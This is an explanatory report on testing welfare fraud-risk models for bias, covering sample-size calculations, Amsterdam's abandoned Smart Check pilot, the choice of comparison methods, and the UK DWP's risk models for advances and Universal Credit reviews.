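Suppose the true false positive rate is 10% for settled claimants and 15% for frequent movers. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% *power*) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of correctly paid claimants needed in each group is then:

n = 7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 680

The 7.85 comes from choosing 80% and 5%. The terms in brackets measure how much chance affects each group's result, and 0.05 is the difference between the rates. To detect a difference half as large, 10% against 12.5%, the trial would need about 2,500 in each group.

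The agency does not know beforehand who is correctly paid, so it has to draw more claims than this. If 6% of settled claimants and 21% of frequent movers are overpaid, it would need about 730 settled claimants and 865 frequent movers. A national agency could do this, and a large city might be able to if it draws extra frequent movers.

Testing the detector on homeless claimants is much harder. If they make up 1% of the caseload, a simple random sample would need about 86,500 claims to include 865 of them. Sampling them at a higher rate helps. A very large comparison group also helps, because the trial then needs only about 400 correctly paid homeless claimants. With 100, the trial could reliably detect a difference only if their false positive rate were more than twice the 10% rate for everyone else.

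If an agency can find only 50 homeless people to test the model on, and the model flags five of them, the measured rate is 10% but the true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 22%. A finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the model is fair to homeless people. The agency should publish the range, and could narrow it by combining several years of audits or working with other agencies that use the same model. It should also look separately at people registered at a charity's postal address, whose moves may not appear on file.

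Comparing many groups creates the opposite risk, which is finding a difference where none exists. With eight independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one such false alarm is 34%, so analysts should choose the main comparisons before they see the results.

### Smart Check and its fifteen variables

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records and make unannounced home visits. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The Smart Check model was supposed to take over this first screening, flag fewer people and be right more often. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the city's aim as keeping vulnerable people out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible. The city projected that the model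 would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Much of what outsiders know about the project comes from a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Amsterdam began designing the model in 2019 and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 variables, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which could act as proxies for ethnicity.

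The model was an *explainable boosting machine*, which calculates a separate contribution for each variable and adds these up to give a score, so staff can see which variables raised it. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to investigators. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry for the model, one investigator then checked whether the application merited an investigation, a second carried it out and a third employee made the final decision.

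### The claimants' council objects

Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, the city's personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the plan. The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others that represents the city's claimants, did not approve it. The council first heard about the plan in autumn 2021, and its comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age.

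In March 2022 the council still wanted the project stopped, writing that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It also called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Open Research Amsterdam, a city website, accurately credits the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use, but does not mention that the council had asked for the project to end.

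The argument about proportionality is weaker than it looks, because caseworkers were already screening every application by hand for the same 3%. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, agreed that this process was also discriminatory and said the council had always held that view. The council therefore objected to how the city treated applicants in general, and a fairer model would not have resolved that objection.

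### What the first test found

The city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The test had one of the main features of a good trial, but the experts did not reinvestigate the unflagged applications. For those, the city relied on its caseworkers' earlier judgement.

The city chose to judge fairness by the false positive share, in order to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also convenient because it requires investigating only the flagged cases. Lighthouse gives all four measures for the original model:

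| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city divided the number of wrongly flagged applicants in each group by the size of the whole group, and on that measure non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. But among applicants with nothing to investigate, they were 70% more likely to be flagged. The percentages imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications in the data merited investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. Because applicants with nothing to investigate were a smaller part of the non-Dutch group, the city's measure made the gap look narrower. The same would happen with frequent movers if the agency's records contained more errors for them.

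In the first test, the model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers showed the opposite bias and wrongly flagged more women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting the training data

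To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60 of 100 non-Western cases and 45 of 100 Western ones had merited investigation, or 52.5% overall. Counting each of the 60 as 0.875 of a case and each of the 45 as about 1.17 makes both totals 52.5. Among cases that had not merited investigation, non-Western ones count for more and Western ones for less. Nationality and outcome are then unrelated in the training data, so variables that merely indicate nationality are less useful to the model for predicting the outcome.

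Reweighting nearly equalised the false positive share for Western and non-Western applicants. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children, which the city had not tried to fix, also grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain districts.

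His warning applies to housing too. The city gave Lighthouse data that compare applicants by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood, but not by number of addresses, which the model also used. It is therefore unknown whether Smart Check wrongly flagged frequent movers more often than other people. The city could have made this comparison without asking applicants about their finances or collecting any other new data about them.

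### The live pilot

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real investigations. The pilot ran from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse. The model flagged more people than the old process had, and was hardly better at finding applications that merited investigation. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones.

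The model may have flagged extra people because more than half of its training cases had merited investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7%. If 7% is close to the true rate, a score of 0.56 from a model trained on an even split corresponds to a probability of about 9%. Lighthouse concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

Lighthouse found the reversed bias harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a gap that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time. If it wrongly flagged 160 men and 195 women, the gap would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. The outcomes also depended partly on staff judgement, since the city admitted that staff could interpret "worth investigating" in different ways.

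The accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center's article says a human reviewed each one alongside the model, while Lighthouse says the model completely replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The Algorithm Register's description is closer to Lighthouse's, because it says staff check applications after the model labels them, and someone who already knows the label is not making an independent choice.

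### Why the city stopped

In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify a model with such bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, agreed that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate, but his team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping meant going back to caseworkers whose choices the city had already found to be biased. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had helped shape the project, opposed any further attempt.

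Stopping was the right decision, because the model had failed at both of its purposes while real applicants were bearing the consequences. Berkers is also right that stopping did nothing about the caseworkers' bias. His colleagues could have kept testing without those consequences for applicants by going back to hidden scores. The 2024 letter to the council instead describes a pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by a signal, to see whether bias plays a role. The random checks would provide the comparison group that Smart Check never had.

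The Algorithm Register's entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as no longer in use. It still includes as advantages that the model identifies applications worth investigating better than staff do and treats almost all groups more equally, which the pilot contradicted.

### What to compare the model with

A model can look good because the agency compares it with a weak alternative. In its 2017 pilot, Rotterdam compared high scorers only with a random group, and Amsterdam compared its model only with caseworkers. Once investigators have checked every claim in a random sample, analysts can compare any number of methods on the same cases with almost no extra work.

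Every trial should compare the detector with random selection, a simple rule and caseworkers' judgement. Random selection shows what the agency would find without targeting. The rule should have a clear link to benefit law, such as flagging claims where the declared income differs from the employer's report. Caseworkers should choose claims from the files before anyone investigates. The agency should select the same number of claims with each method, because investigating more claims usually uncovers more overpayments.

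In this invented trial, investigators check 1,000 frequent movers and 1,000 other claimants, and find that 20% of each group is overpaid. Each method picks 400 claims.

| Method | Overpayments found | False positive rate, frequent movers | False positive rate, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 80 | 20% | 20% |
| Simple rule | 160 | 15% | 15% |
| Caseworkers | 120 | 22.5% | 12.5% |
| Model | 170 | 21% | 7.5% |

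If the agency tested its model only against random selection, it would report that the model finds more than twice as many overpayments. The model also finds more overpayments than caseworkers do, and wrongly flags slightly fewer frequent movers. But the comparison with the rule should make the agency hesitate. The model finds ten more overpayments than the rule, but it is almost three times as likely to flag a correctly paid frequent mover as another correctly paid claimant. The frequent mover is even slightly more likely to be flagged by the model than by random selection.

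The model found ten more overpayments than the rule, but this might not be a real advantage. If both found the same 120 overpayments, the model found another 50 that the rule missed, and the rule found another 40 that the model missed. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time if the two were equally good at finding overpayments. Analysts also have to weight the results before applying them to the whole caseload, because frequent movers make up half of this sample but a far smaller share of all claimants.

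In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts objects more broadly that people can only really establish discrimination once it has happened, and that preventing fraud may be a better use of effort than adjusting an algorithm afterwards. A trial with hidden scores partly addresses her first point, since it can reveal unequal flags before anyone receives one. Following her second point, the agency could also test prevention as an alternative by phoning a random half of the high scorers to help them with their declarations, then checking whether they have fewer overpayments than the other half a year later.

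### DWP's tests of its advances model

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, Currie and Spring (2025) used 51 freedom of information requests, seven of which DWP fully answered, to piece together how the department uses risk models. They report that DWP's equality analysis of the advances model found bias by age, disability, marital status and nationality. They also report that DWP was piloting at least four other models at the time of the requests. One concerned housing, and the others looked for undeclared partners, self-employed earnings and savings.

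A departmental assessment quoted by Civil Service World found that the model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, but that those referrals were less likely to be correct. It concluded that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect".

If a model refers one group more often than another, but a smaller share of that group's referrals are correct, it is probably giving that group scores that are too high. Suppose it refers 50 of 1,000 younger claimants, and 25 of those referrals (50%) are correct. It also refers 80 of 1,000 older claimants, and 28 (35%) are correct. The 30 extra referrals found only three more problems. If older claimants were simply riskier, we would expect their referrals to be correct at least as often as those of younger claimants.

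DWP had fully measured the potential for discrimination only for age, because it lacked data on the other protected characteristics of high-risk claimants. Amnesty International told MPs that the design of the data systems prevented tests for race or gender. The results for disability, marital status and nationality must therefore rest on incomplete data. Neither account includes deprivation or the number of moves among the characteristics, so these analyses cannot show whether the model treats frequent movers fairly.

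In *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, Foxglove, a campaign group that took legal action against the department, quotes the head of Universal Credit as saying "you have to have bias to catch fraudsters". In one sense this is true, because any method that beats random selection has to treat some claims as riskier than others. But the result for over-35s is a different kind of bias, because it leads staff to check more people and be right less often.

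### A new model for Universal Credit reviews

In the October 2026 exchange between Spencer and Greenwood, the question was how many claims DWP's models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals proved right and how the results differed by protected characteristic. DWP gave none of these figures and replied that no model refers claims directly for fraud investigation.

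Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to identify claims for Targeted Case Reviews, with staff making all the decisions. The two statements are compatible, because a review is not officially a fraud investigation. Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a review checks whether a claimant is getting the right amount, and can find that she is getting too little. Claimants may find it hard to notice the difference between a review and an investigation, and the IBTimes UK article mentions concerns about stress, bias and transparency.

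The model could affect a great many people. According to DWP, staff had already reviewed more than a million cases and stopped over £1 billion in incorrect payments, and the department expects that total to reach £13.6 billion by 2030.

DWP is unusually well placed to test this model properly because it has a large review staff and a yearly random sample of claims. It estimates that 21% of Universal Credit claims are overpaid, so a sample of 2,000 would include about 420 overpaid claimants and 1,580 correctly paid ones. If DWP drew half of the sample from people with several recent addresses, both groups would include enough correctly paid claimants to detect the difference between 10% and 15%.
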